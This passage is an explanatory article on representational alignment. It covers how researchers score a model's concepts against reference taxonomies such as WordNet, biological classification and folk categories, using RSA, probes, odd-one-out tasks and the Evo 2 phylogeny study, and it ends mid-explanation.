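# Whose taxonomy should be the standard for calling a model's concepts human-aligned?

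## What is compared when a model's concepts are called human-aligned?

When a language model processes the word "bat", or an image model processes a photograph of one, each layer of its neural network computes a long list of numbers, called the model's representation of that input. These numbers result from training and have no labels, so researchers often study how the lists for different inputs relate to one another, such as whether the list for "bat" is closer to the one for "mouse" or the one for "swallow".

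If a model represents bats as more like mice than like swallows, and people judge them the same way, the model and people agree on that comparison. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses the term representational alignment for the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. It offers a common framework because cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers were all measuring this under different names. In the framework, the researcher controls five parts of a study: the data (the items shown), the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings (which put the measurements in a comparable form), and an alignment function that reduces the comparison to one number.

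The model is compared with a second system, which in the simplest case is a group of people who judge the same items. Often, though, researchers instead use a category system (the reference taxonomy), such as a dictionary hierarchy or the classification biologists use. A taxonomy has no internal states to measure. Somebody wrote it for some purpose, and the resulting score depends on which taxonomy the researcher chose.

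### Representational similarity analysis

A common way to get that number is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Nobody knew which unit of a computer model should correspond to which recording channel in a brain. RSA doesn't need that correspondence, because it compares the distances between items in the model with the distances between the same items in the brain.

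The researcher first chooses the items. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five animals give 10 pairs and a hundred give 4,950.

Next comes the model's distance table. The researcher feeds in each item, records the representation at some layer, and computes a distance for every pair. One usual choice is the cosine distance,

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

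which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The choice of layer is not innocent: Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that decisions about where to take the measurement can radically change the result. For a closed model, whose internals outsiders cannot see, there is a substitute. Researchers can prompt it to rate how similar two things are and fill in the table from the ratings, a method that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, borrow from cognitive psychology.

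The third step is to get a reference table for the same pairs, which can come from almost any source. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists dissimilarity judgments, how often people confuse two items, reaction times, and hypotheses, such as that items sharing a feature should be close together. If the source is a taxonomy, the researcher counts steps in the tree, for example from one item up to the smallest group that contains both. To get the table from people, the researcher collects ratings or asks them to sort cards into piles.

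A distance table assumes that A is as far from B as B is from A, along with other rules of distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break such rules, and Ku and colleagues think his objection also bears on AI systems, because they store information as vectors. They also note that "similar" is ambiguous by design in these experiments. A person who rates bat against swallow may be thinking of shape, habits or ancestry, but the table records only the rating.

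Last, the researcher correlates the two tables, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the pairs in each table from closest to farthest, give tied pairs the average of the ranks they occupy, and compute an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)(s_k-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the rank of pair $k$ in the model's table and $s_k$ is its rank in the reference table. A score of 1 means the same order throughout, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no consistent relation. Nili and colleagues use ranks because researchers rarely want to assume that distances in the two tables are proportional, so they ask a model to predict only the order of the distances.

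When the reference is a group of people, a model usually can't reach a correlation of 1 because the people disagree among themselves. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) gets an upper bound by correlating each participant's table with the average over all participants, and a lower bound by leaving that participant out of the average. A taxonomy printed in a book has no such ceiling because the disagreement was settled or dropped before publication, so the lack of a ceiling doesn't show that the taxonomy is a firmer standard.

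### Four kinds of standard

Reference taxonomies for living things come in roughly four kinds.

A lexical standard takes its groups from the vocabulary of a language. The usual one is WordNet, a hand-built English database that arranges word senses under more general terms, called hypernyms. For example, "bird" is a hypernym of "robin".

A scientific standard takes its groups from biology. It may use Linnaean classification or a phylogeny. Linnaean classification is the ranked system of species, genus, family and order, which biologists traditionally based on visible traits. A phylogeny is a tree of evolutionary descent, which they now infer mostly from DNA.

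A folk-biological standard is a folk taxonomy, a community's shared, everyday classification of living things. Anthropologists work it out by asking people what living things are called and which ones belong together.

The fourth kind collects judgments of the same items from people in several cultures. A researcher can then score a model against what the judgments have in common across cultures, or against each culture's judgments separately.

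Evidence from language suggests that the populations will differ. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe work by Thompson and others, who compared the semantic neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings (which other meanings lie near each) in 41 languages. The neighbourhoods matched best across languages for number and kinship, and much less well for natural kinds, which include animals and plants.

### Five animals, two tables

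A small case shows how much can hang on the choice. Take a bat, a mouse, a swallow, a dolphin and a tuna.

In the scientific taxonomy, the bat, mouse and dolphin are all mammals, so any two of them are at distance 1. The swallow joins them one level up, among the vertebrates descended from four-limbed ancestors, so it is at distance 2 from each mammal. The tuna shares only the broader group of all vertebrates with the others, so it is at distance 3 from each of them.

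The other table comes from an imagined community that groups the bat with the swallow, since both fly, and the dolphin with the tuna, since both swim. Those two pairs get distance 1 and every other pair gets 2. The scheme is invented for the arithmetic, and how real communities classify bats is a separate empirical question.

Both sets of ranks run from 1 to 10 and average 5.5. The last column multiplies the two deviations from that average.

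| Pair | Scientific distance | Rank | Folk distance | Rank | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat–mouse | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| bat–dolphin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| mouse–dolphin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| bat–swallow | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| mouse–swallow | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| dolphin–swallow | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| bat–tuna | 3 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 | +3.0 |
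| mouse–tuna | 3 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 | +3.0 |
| swallow–tuna | 3 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 | +3.0 |
| dolphin–tuna | 3 | 8.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −12.0 |

The products sum to −12.5. The squared deviations sum to 73.5 for the scientific ranks and 40 for the folk ranks, so

$$\rho = \frac{-12.5}{\sqrt{73.5 \times 40}} \approx -0.23.$$

A model whose distances match the scientific table perfectly scores 1 against that table and −0.23 against the folk scheme, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A model that matches the folk scheme perfectly also scores −0.23 against the scientific table.

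Ten pairs are very few, and −0.23 does not measure how far real folk and scientific classifications disagree. Nearly all of the negative correlation comes from one pair, dolphin and tuna. The bat and the swallow seem to be just as flagrant a disagreement, but they raise the score slightly because science puts them at a middling distance. Removing the dolphin and recalculating with the other four animals changes the correlation to +0.28, which illustrates Sucholutsky and colleagues' caution that measured alignment can depend dramatically on the dataset.

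Taxonomies also produce many ties, since a tree with three levels has only three possible distances. For references that predict many ties, Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> instead of Spearman's rank correlation, which can favour a crude scheme over the true one. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> is the number of comparisons between pairs that the two tables order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of comparisons. For the five animals it is −0.11. With this many ties, even the scientific table scores only 0.73 against itself.

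### Other routes to a score

RSA is one method among several, and the others need a standard just as much.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a category from a model's representations. If it can tell mammals from non-mammals on items it has not seen, the representations contain information about that distinction. But someone has to supply the labels, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts as one of probing's two main challenges. The other is that probes detect correlations, which need not be what drives the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) likewise notes that decoding a concept does not show that the model relies on it to make predictions. A probe can also do well by memorising individual words, so careful researchers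 compare it with a control probe trained on random labels.

Probes are also more permissive than RSA. One model could easily support a good probe for "mammal" and a good probe for "flies", and so pass on both schemes. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe two systems that hold exactly the same information, one with 99% of its neurons devoted to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other with the reverse. Regression rates the two as identical because, like a linear probe, it can reweight the neurons, while RSA rates them as very dissimilar. Both results are valid, because a probe tests whether a distinction is available in the model and RSA measures how much of the representation that distinction takes up relative to others.

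In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) finds the two items whose representations in the model are closest and counts the third as the model's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which the model and people choose the same item. The five animals form ten triplets, but only six have an odd one out under the invented folk scheme, because in the other four all three distances are equal. A model that matches the scientific taxonomy agrees with the folk scheme on one of those six (bat, swallow and tuna, where the tuna is the odd one out under both), so it scores 17%, about half the 33% expected from guessing.

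In the same paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether image models that were better at labelling photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, also did better on triplets. When the right answers came from the superclasses of CIFAR-100, broad groups into which another image collection sorts its 100 classes, the two were closely correlated. When the right answers were the choices of online workers looking at photographs of everyday objects, the correlation was 0.099, close to zero. The models date from 2022 and earlier, so the figure is out of date as an assessment of image models, but it still shows that two reasonable-looking answer keys can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

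A linear transformation fitted to some of the human choices also substantially improved the match on images not used in the fitting. So "aligned" can describe either the model's original representations or representations corrected using human choices, and readers need to know which.

The remaining method starts from inside the model. A feature is one learned unit or direction that researchers propose stands for a concept, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature and match it to a label. Suppose a feature is active for bats, mice and dolphins. It fits the scientific label "mammal" well, but it cuts across the fliers and swimmers of the invented folk taxonomy, so a benchmark built on the folk labels would score it poorly. The choice of inputs affects the result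 here too. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which neurons seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another.

### Three different claims

Whichever route a researcher takes, the phrase "human-aligned" can cover three claims.

One claim is that the model's distances between concepts match the world. A high score against a phylogeny supports this claim. People discovered the phylogeny, but whether the claim is true doesn't depend on how people classify dolphins.

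Another claim is that the distances between a model's concepts match those in a language. A high score against WordNet supports this claim only for English, and only as WordNet's editors arranged it. English speakers may not sort animals the way WordNet does, and a language model trained on English text could easily have learned WordNet's arrangement from that text.

The third claim is that the model's distances match how a group of people sort, rate or choose. Only this claim is directly about human concepts, and it is incomplete until someone names the group. Sucholutsky and colleagues discuss this as a risk, calling it paramount to consider which humans a system is being aligned towards, since the choice is often implicit in the design. In the five-animal case, "people" could mean biologists or the invented community, and the same model would be perfectly aligned with one and slightly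 anti-aligned with the other. Evidence for one of the three claims supports another only to the extent that their standards agree.

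## What does a match with WordNet show?

A high score against WordNet shows at least that a model's distances resemble those in one network of English words. Researchers often take such a score as evidence about human concepts too. Whether that is justified depends partly on how WordNet was built.

George Miller, a psychologist at Princeton, started WordNet in the 1980s because he was interested in how people store words. In *WordNet* (1988), he presented it as a reference system based on "theories of lexical memory". Its lexicographers grouped words into synsets, which are sets of words that share one sense, such as "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, so the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball have separate entries.

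Hypernym links join the synsets into a hierarchy. *Nouns in WordNet* (1990) explains that these links follow ordinary definitions, which typically give a more general term plus what sets the thing apart. Other relations got less attention. *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (Cao, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 82,115 noun synsets, more than 90% have a hypernym but only 25% are linked to a whole that they are part of.

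WordNet's hierarchy looks like the type hierarchies that AI programs use for reasoning, but Kaplan and Schubert (2001) warned in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet* that it was not designed for that purpose.

### From dog to animal

In WordNet 3.0, the main route from "dog" up to "animal" has seven steps. The last column of the table below is a rough judgment about everyday English, not a measurement.

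| Node | Steps above "dog" | Would an ordinary speaker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | Yes |
| canine | 1 | Rarely as a noun for the animal |
| carnivore | 2 | Yes, but for any meat-eater, sharks included |
| placental mammal | 3 | No |
| mammal | 4 | Yes, mostly from school |
| vertebrate | 5 | Seldom outside a biology lesson |
| chordate | 6 | No |
| animal | 7 | Yes |

"Dog" has a second hypernym, "domestic animal", which is directly under "animal", so this path from "dog" to "animal" takes only two steps. The longer path follows zoology, while this one reflects what people do with dogs. WordNet also mixes the two kinds of category just below "animal", where "chordate" and "invertebrate" appear beside "pet" and "pest".

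WordNet's depth is uneven too. "Bat" is one step below "placental mammal" and "dog" is three, although neither word is more general in everyday speech. WordNet groups bats with mice rather than with swallows, as zoologists do.

To turn the hierarchy into numbers, researchers usually use one of two measures. Path similarity depends only on $d$, the smallest number of steps from one synset to the other through a hypernym they share (a synset counts as its own hypernym here):

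$$\text{path}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+d}.$$

Wu–Palmer similarity, which Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed in 1994, also takes account of how deep in the hierarchy the shared hypernym lies:

$$\text{WP}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth}(\text{shared hypernym})}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}.$$

The top node, "entity", has depth 1. By the long route "organism" has depth 6, "carnivore" 12, and "dog", "wolf" and "cat" 14 each.

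| Pair | Shared hypernym | Steps | Path similarity | Wu–Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | canine | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 26/28 = 0.93 |
| dog, cat | carnivore | 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 24/28 = 0.86 |
| plant, animal | organism | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

Path similarity makes plants and animals as alike as dogs and wolves. Wu–Palmer corrects that, but it makes plants and animals as alike as dogs and cats. Few people are likely to agree with either.

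The shortcut also distorts distances. "Dog" has a path similarity of 0.33 to "animal", while "wolf", which has no "domestic animal" link, has only 0.125. Some researchers therefore prune the network before measuring distances. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) keeps only the parent that gives the deepest route, which removes the shortcut. As a result, two papers that report a match with WordNet can have used different distances.

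### The hierarchy inside a language model

The best-known evidence that language models contain something like WordNet comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a theory of what a concept's vector should do.

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $\lambda$ and has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. Adding a vector $\ell$ to $\lambda$ therefore changes the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_0$ by $\ell \cdot (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$.

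Suppose that $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents "animal" and nothing else. Adding it should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour "dog" over "cat", so the two words must have the same dot product with it. Park and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole categories and prove, for an ideal model, that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

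The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. The proof needs only that all birds are animals. WordNet is used to test the idea on many categories at once.

They tested the 593 noun synsets that cover at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They first "whitened" the unembeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Then they estimated each synset's vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a synset and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, but shifted the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The right angles also appeared. A second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave largely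 similar results.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles for categories filled with random objects, and even for unembeddings that had never been trained, so the angles alone don't show that a model has learned WordNet's categories. A toy example shows why. Take six words whose vectors are all at right angles and of length 1, and call the first three "bleggs". Let the blegg vector be the average of those three. Its dot products with the first word and with itself are both 1/3, so the equation holds for a meaningless category. Whitening pushes the word vectors of real vocabularies towards equal lengths and right angles, and in a space of 2,048 dimensions, Gemma-2B's size, random vectors are nearly at right angles anyway (their cosines are typically around 0.02).

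Park and colleagues ran controls that answer part of the objection. The right angles disappeared when they swapped in a randomly chosen parent, and also when they shuffled the unembeddings among words and estimated parent and child from independently chosen samples. Still, the right angles look like the weakest part of the evidence. The held-out words are better evidence that the words WordNet groups together do have something in common in Gemma, because shuffling eliminates that result entirely. But the large-scale test used only WordNet, so it can't show that WordNet fits better than a grouping by habitat would. And when Park and colleagues wanted a clear picture of "animal" for their figures, they found WordNet's categories "not the most intuitive" and instead asked ChatGPT for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects.

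Nava and Wyart propose that the geometry arises because words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, a tendency that falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Using only this assumption, they predicted the structure of the vectors in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from word co-occurrence. The second main direction of variation should separate plants from animals, and the next ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B fit the prediction much better than shuffled versions did. Vectors computed only from the fitted exponential curve also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles.

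So a model can acquire this structure by learning which English words occur together, without a special mechanism for categories. That supports the claim that the model matches a language, but it doesn't rule out a match with human concepts, since people write the text and presumably have a reason for mentioning trees and plants together. Nava and Wyart excluded candidate words with more than one sense and tested small, regular pieces of the hierarchy, so their account may not hold for less regular parts.

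### Two studies that score models against it

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) examines whether learning from pictures changes a language model's categories. The paper compares seven language models with versions that other developers had trained further on images and text. Its test, TaxonomiGQA, describes a scene in words and asks a question that uses a more general term, such as whether there is a mammal when the scene contains a dog. A model gets credit only if it also answers correctly when that term is replaced with each of four that don't apply, such as "fruit". In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, even though the test has no images.

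Qin and colleagues then used RSA to test whether image training had changed the categories themselves. They computed concept vectors with Park and colleagues' method and compared the similarities between them with WordNet's path similarities. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.43 for all fourteen models, and image training made almost no difference. The two models in each pair correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.99. They conclude that image training helps a model use its knowledge of categories but leaves that knowledge largely unchanged.

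WordNet's faults hardly matter for that conclusion, because the same faults apply to both models in a pair. The figure of about 0.4 is harder to interpret because it has no noise ceiling. The models could be far from WordNet or about as close as such crude distances allow. Most of the same models did well when the team simply asked whether a cat is a feline or an animal, so a model can evidently place things in the right categories and still space those categories differently from WordNet.

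Before building the questions, Qin and colleagues also dropped about a quarter of the nouns (315 of 1,216), many because the terms above them in the hierarchy were too abstract or because their place in WordNet was odd ("bubble" is listed as a kind of ball). These decisions were sensible, but they relied on the researchers' own intuitions about categories.

In the other study, *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained image models to match brain scans of three people looking at photographs. They used 150 object categories for training and kept 50 for testing. To find out whether the models had acquired a human-like hierarchy, they compared them with WordNet, which they explicitly took "as a representation of human conceptual hierarchy".

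For CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images, the brain training raised the correlation with WordNet from 0.64 to between 0.69 and 0.70, so most of the agreement was already there. Chen and colleagues write that models without the brain training showed "no such alignment", which is hard to reconcile with the 0.64. The photographs also come from ImageNet, whose categories are WordNet synsets, so the choice of photographs already favours WordNet.

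The study has better evidence for its thesis than the match with WordNet. On an odd-one-out task, the model's agreement with people's actual choices rose from 43.74% to 49.94%, where guessing gives 33.3%. This comparison doesn't assume that WordNet represents people's concepts.

### Do English speakers agree with WordNet?

Cao and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They asked 48 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada to complete sentences such as "a dog is a kind of a ...". The sentences covered 1,304 nouns and six relations, including hypernymy, parts and opposites. Four workers saw each sentence, and each could give up to five words. After cleaning the data, the team had 28,494 triplets, each containing a noun, a relation and a worker's answer.

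For more than 60% of the triplets, WordNet has no direct link between the two words. The match rate is especially low for hypernyms, at under 10%. But requiring a direct link counts "a dog is an animal" as missing, because the direct hypernyms of "dog" are "canine" and "domestic animal". Allowing links through intermediate nodes is fairer to WordNet and adds 1,895 hypernym triplets to the 932 direct matches, but the total is still only about a quarter of the 11,739 hypernym triplets.

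The team also tested whether people give a hypernym more often when it is closer in WordNet. The tendency was very weak. The rank correlation between path length and how often people gave the word was −0.09 for hypernyms and −0.18 for hyponyms. Cao and colleagues suggest that people choose words at the basic level, the level they name most readily, while lexicographers writing a definition choose the next more general term.

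These numbers are limited evidence. Nobody told the workers which sense of a word to use, and they had to answer in single words, which ruled out "domestic animal". The two correlations also cover only pairs in which WordNet places one word above the other. Most pairs in an RSA table are like dog and cat, and the study didn't measure how similar people find those. It does show that the number of steps up the hierarchy is a poor guide to which hypernyms come to mind, and the WordNet comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues both rely on counting steps.

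In 2001, Aldo Gangemi, Nicola Guarino and Alessandro Oltramari had already raised a different, more philosophical objection. They analysed the top levels of WordNet and argued that it used one kind of link for several different relations. Some links joined an individual to a kind, as if Paris were a type of city. Others put a role above a kind. For example, WordNet puts "dog" under "domestic animal", but a dog that goes wild stops being domestic and is still a dog. Version 2.1 later gave individuals their own kind of link and put all nouns under a single top node, but WordNet still puts some roles above kinds.

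*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2025) cites that critique as the reason for not using WordNet. Its method, ExpertLens, finds the neurons that best detect each concept and measures how many of them two concepts share. To test for hierarchy, the researchers wrote their own list of ten domains with four members each. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also responded to "animal", against 8% or less in the comparison sets. The list is more intuitive than a WordNet category like "chordate", but it is very small, and the hierarchy test relies on one team's intuition instead of that of WordNet's lexicographers.

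WordNet's defenders have a strong case here. WordNet covers tens of thousands of noun senses, and it's public, so anyone can recompute a model's score. Trained lexicographers wrote it without knowing which model it would be used to judge. By contrast, crowd workers get tired and make mistakes, and a hand-picked list of forty concepts can unintentionally favor its author's hypothesis.

WordNet is easiest to defend as a standard for deciding whether something belongs to a category. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses it to build guessing games in which a model must discover a hidden category such as "animal". When GPT-5.2-Chat judged whether items and guesses fitted the category, it agreed almost perfectly with a human who had checked them against WordNet (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement). Yet even here the researchers cut 17,905 possible games to 100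 by hand, because so many subcategories involved rare words, such as "pocketed bat", that few people would know.

It seems reasonable, then, to use WordNet to test whether a model knows that dogs are mammals. It seems less reasonable to use its step counts to measure how people organise animals, because the lexicographers never tried to record that.

### Wordnets in other languages

A match with wordnets in several languages may show something broader than a match with the English one, depending on how the other wordnets were built. Under the "expand" method, translators find equivalents for the English synsets and keep the English links. Under the "merge" method, lexicographers build a hierarchy from the language's own dictionaries and then connect it to the English one.

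Expanding is quicker, but it runs into lexical gaps, where one language has no word for a category that another language names. *Ontology and the Lexicon* (Hirst, 2003) defines a lexicon as a list of the words in a language with some knowledge of how each is used, so a category without a word has no obvious place in one. English separates mice from rats, while the everyday Japanese word *nezumi* covers both. A translator can attach *nezumi* to both English synsets, but this makes one Japanese category look like two senses. Attaching it to "rodent" would make it cover squirrels and beavers too. The translator could also add a new node, but then the Japanese hierarchy no longer matches the English one.

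Gaps in the other direction are easier to miss. If Japanese has a word for a group of animals that English speakers don't name, a translator working down a list of English synsets will never come across it.

An expanded wordnet also has the same distances between concepts as Princeton's wherever the translators kept the links. A model that scores equally well against both wordnets has therefore matched the same tree twice, and the second score is not evidence of how Japanese speakers group animals. A merged wordnet could provide an independent check, although its step counts would still depend on how finely its editors had divided each branch.

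## Is scientific classification a neutral standard?

Scientific classification covers two systems, Linnaean classification and phylogeny, which can put the same animals at different distances. Biology therefore doesn't offer a single standard, though its systems seem not to depend on any one language.

### Ranks and descent

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus classified living things more than a century before Darwin published his theory of evolution. In 1735 he listed dolphins among the fish, and in 1758 he moved them to the mammals. In 1758 he also put bats in the same order as monkeys and humans.

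Most biologists now want each group to be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all of its descendants. Mammals form a clade, but reptiles in the traditional sense don't, because the group leaves out birds. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so any clade that contains both crocodiles and lizards must also contain birds. Fish aren't a clade either. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to trout, so a clade that contains both trout and lungfish also includes cows and every other four-limbed vertebrate.

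This changes the right answers in an odd-one-out task:

| Triplet | Odd one out in traditional groups | Odd one out by descent |
|---|---|---|
| lizard, crocodile, pigeon | pigeon | lizard |
| trout, lungfish, cow | cow | trout |
| hawk, falcon, parrot | parrot | hawk |

The last row reflects DNA studies, which found that falcons are more closely related to parrots than to hawks. A model that always followed the traditional groups would get all three triplets right by one scientific answer key and all three wrong by the other. These cases are hand-picked, and the two keys agree on many triplets. For example, the swallow is the odd one out among a bat, a mouse and a swallow in both keys.

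The systems also differ in how finely they measure distance. The usual Linnaean hierarchy has seven ranks, so it allows only a few distances. A rank also doesn't represent a fixed amount of evolution, since a family of beetles and a family of birds can differ in age. In a phylogeny, each branch can have a length, in millions of years or in accumulated genetic change, and the distance between two species is the total length of the path between them.

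### A standard under revision

Biologists keep revising both systems, and the revisions affect benchmarks. In 2022 the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records, changed Squamata, the lizards and snakes, from an order to a class and left the order blank. The change left Bio-VQA, the benchmark in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026), without an order question for reptiles. A model that gives a lizard's class as "Reptilia", as older textbooks do, doesn't match the new label. Reptiles make up a tenth of the photographs in the benchmark's classification test, so answering this way could lower a model's accuracy at the rank of class by up to ten percentage points.

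For decades, ornithologists kept several world checklists that disagreed about which bird populations were separate species. In June 2025 an international working group published AviList, a single list of 11,131 species intended to replace two of the main ones, the IOC World Bird List and the Clements Checklist. Ornithologists also revise how they classify individual species. In 2024 the American Ornithological Society merged the common redpoll and the hoary redpoll, two small finches, into one species. By the society's list, a model that couldn't tell them apart was making a mistake in 2023 but not after the merger.

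Rival versions also complicate training models. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) describe labelling 214 million images of organisms from several providers that used inconsistent names for them. They checked the names against GBIF's taxonomy first, then the Catalogue of Life, then the Open Tree of Life. They started with 1.36 million distinct lineages and filtered out 407,000, including synonyms and provisional names.

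Phylogeny isn't arbitrary, because biologists usually revise a tree in response to new evidence. Two laboratories that disagree about where crocodiles belong can sequence more DNA, while two lexicographers who disagree about whether a dog is first of all a carnivore or a pet have no comparable way to settle the question. In that sense, phylogeny has a good claim to be neutral between cultures. It isn't neutral between purposes, though, because someone has to decide to classify by ancestry. A marine ecologist, for example, has good reasons to group dolphins with tuna. Philosophers also disagree about whether any one grouping of living things is the natural one.

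### A tree of life inside a DNA model

The most striking match with a phylogeny comes from Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire looked for evolutionary relationships in the model's representations.

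*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), which reports an attempt to repeat the work, describes the procedure. Goodfire took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which classifies microbes by their genomes. For each species, the researchers sampled stretches of DNA covering about 5% of the genome, ran them through the model, and averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 to get one vector.

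They then measured distances along a curved surface. If the species lie along a horseshoe, for example, the two tips are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, and the distance along the curve may be the one that corresponds to evolutionary distance. To approximate it, the researchers linked each species to its nearest neighbours by angle and took the shortest path through the links, called the geodesic distance. Its Pearson correlation with distance in the evolutionary tree was 0.78.

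Goodfire also trained a linear projection to find a flat subspace in which angles directly predict evolutionary distance. The correlation reached 0.98 on held-out branches of the tree. But this method is closer to a probe than to RSA, because Goodfire fitted the projection to the tree, so ancestry may still take up little of the representation.

The attempted reproduction, on 2,458 species, found much weaker correlations of 0.379 for the geodesic distance and 0.504 for the flat subspace. The second figure was measured on the same species used for the fitting, which should have raised it. For plain cosine distance, the rank correlation was 0.105, against Goodfire's 0.80. Cosine distance needs no neighbour links or fitted projection, so the gap probably comes from an earlier step, either the choice of species or the extraction of the vectors. According to the write-up, the data may be the cause,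 because the species came from three arbitrary chunks of a training set and may have covered the tree unevenly. The work took four and a half days, so it is weak evidence against Goodfire, but a result that varies this much needs a more careful replication.

Some of Evo 2's later training data had lineage tags inserted in the DNA every 131,000 letters, naming the domain, phylum and so on. So the model may have learned part of the classification from these labels, even if the DNA in the experiment had none.

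### Could simpler statistics explain the match?

Related species tend to have similar genomes even by crude measures, such as the share of the letters G and C. This share is about 51% in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and 52% in its relative *Salmonella*. But distantly related species can also have similar shares. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and the tuberculosis bacterium are both at about 66%, although they belong to different phyla. Counting how often each of the $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible six-letter strings occurs gives a far more detailed profile.

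A model that had learned only such profiles could produce distances that track the tree without representing descent. Averaging over many stretches of a genome makes the model unlikely to be comparing the same gene in two species, but it doesn't remove this problem, because averaging preserves genome-wide statistics.

*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) gives some support to this objection. It compares counts of six-letter DNA sequences with the representations of five DNA models on 57 classification tasks. The counts outperformed a small version of Evo 2 on 52 of them. Adding Evo 2's representation to the counts improved performance on only 8 tasks and lowered it on average.

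However, those tasks concern things like where a gene switches on, not ancestry. In the same paper, a linear model using the six-letter counts explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical dimension of Evo 2's representation, the lowest figure for any of the five models. So Evo 2's representation is not simply a table of counts, although the part that matches the tree might be. The obvious control is to compute six-letter distances for Goodfire's own genomes and test whether Evo 2 predicts the tree better than those distances do.

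Another check is to build a tree from the model's distances and compare its branches with the accepted ones, because a correlation over millions of pairs can be high when the broad groups are right but many of the finer branches are wrong. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this check, mainly to models trained on protein sequences, in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. They computed a vector for each protein, measured the distances between vectors, and joined the closest items step by step into a tree.

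Their score is the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance. Each internal branch of a tree splits the items into two sets, and the score is the share of splits that appear in only one of the two trees:

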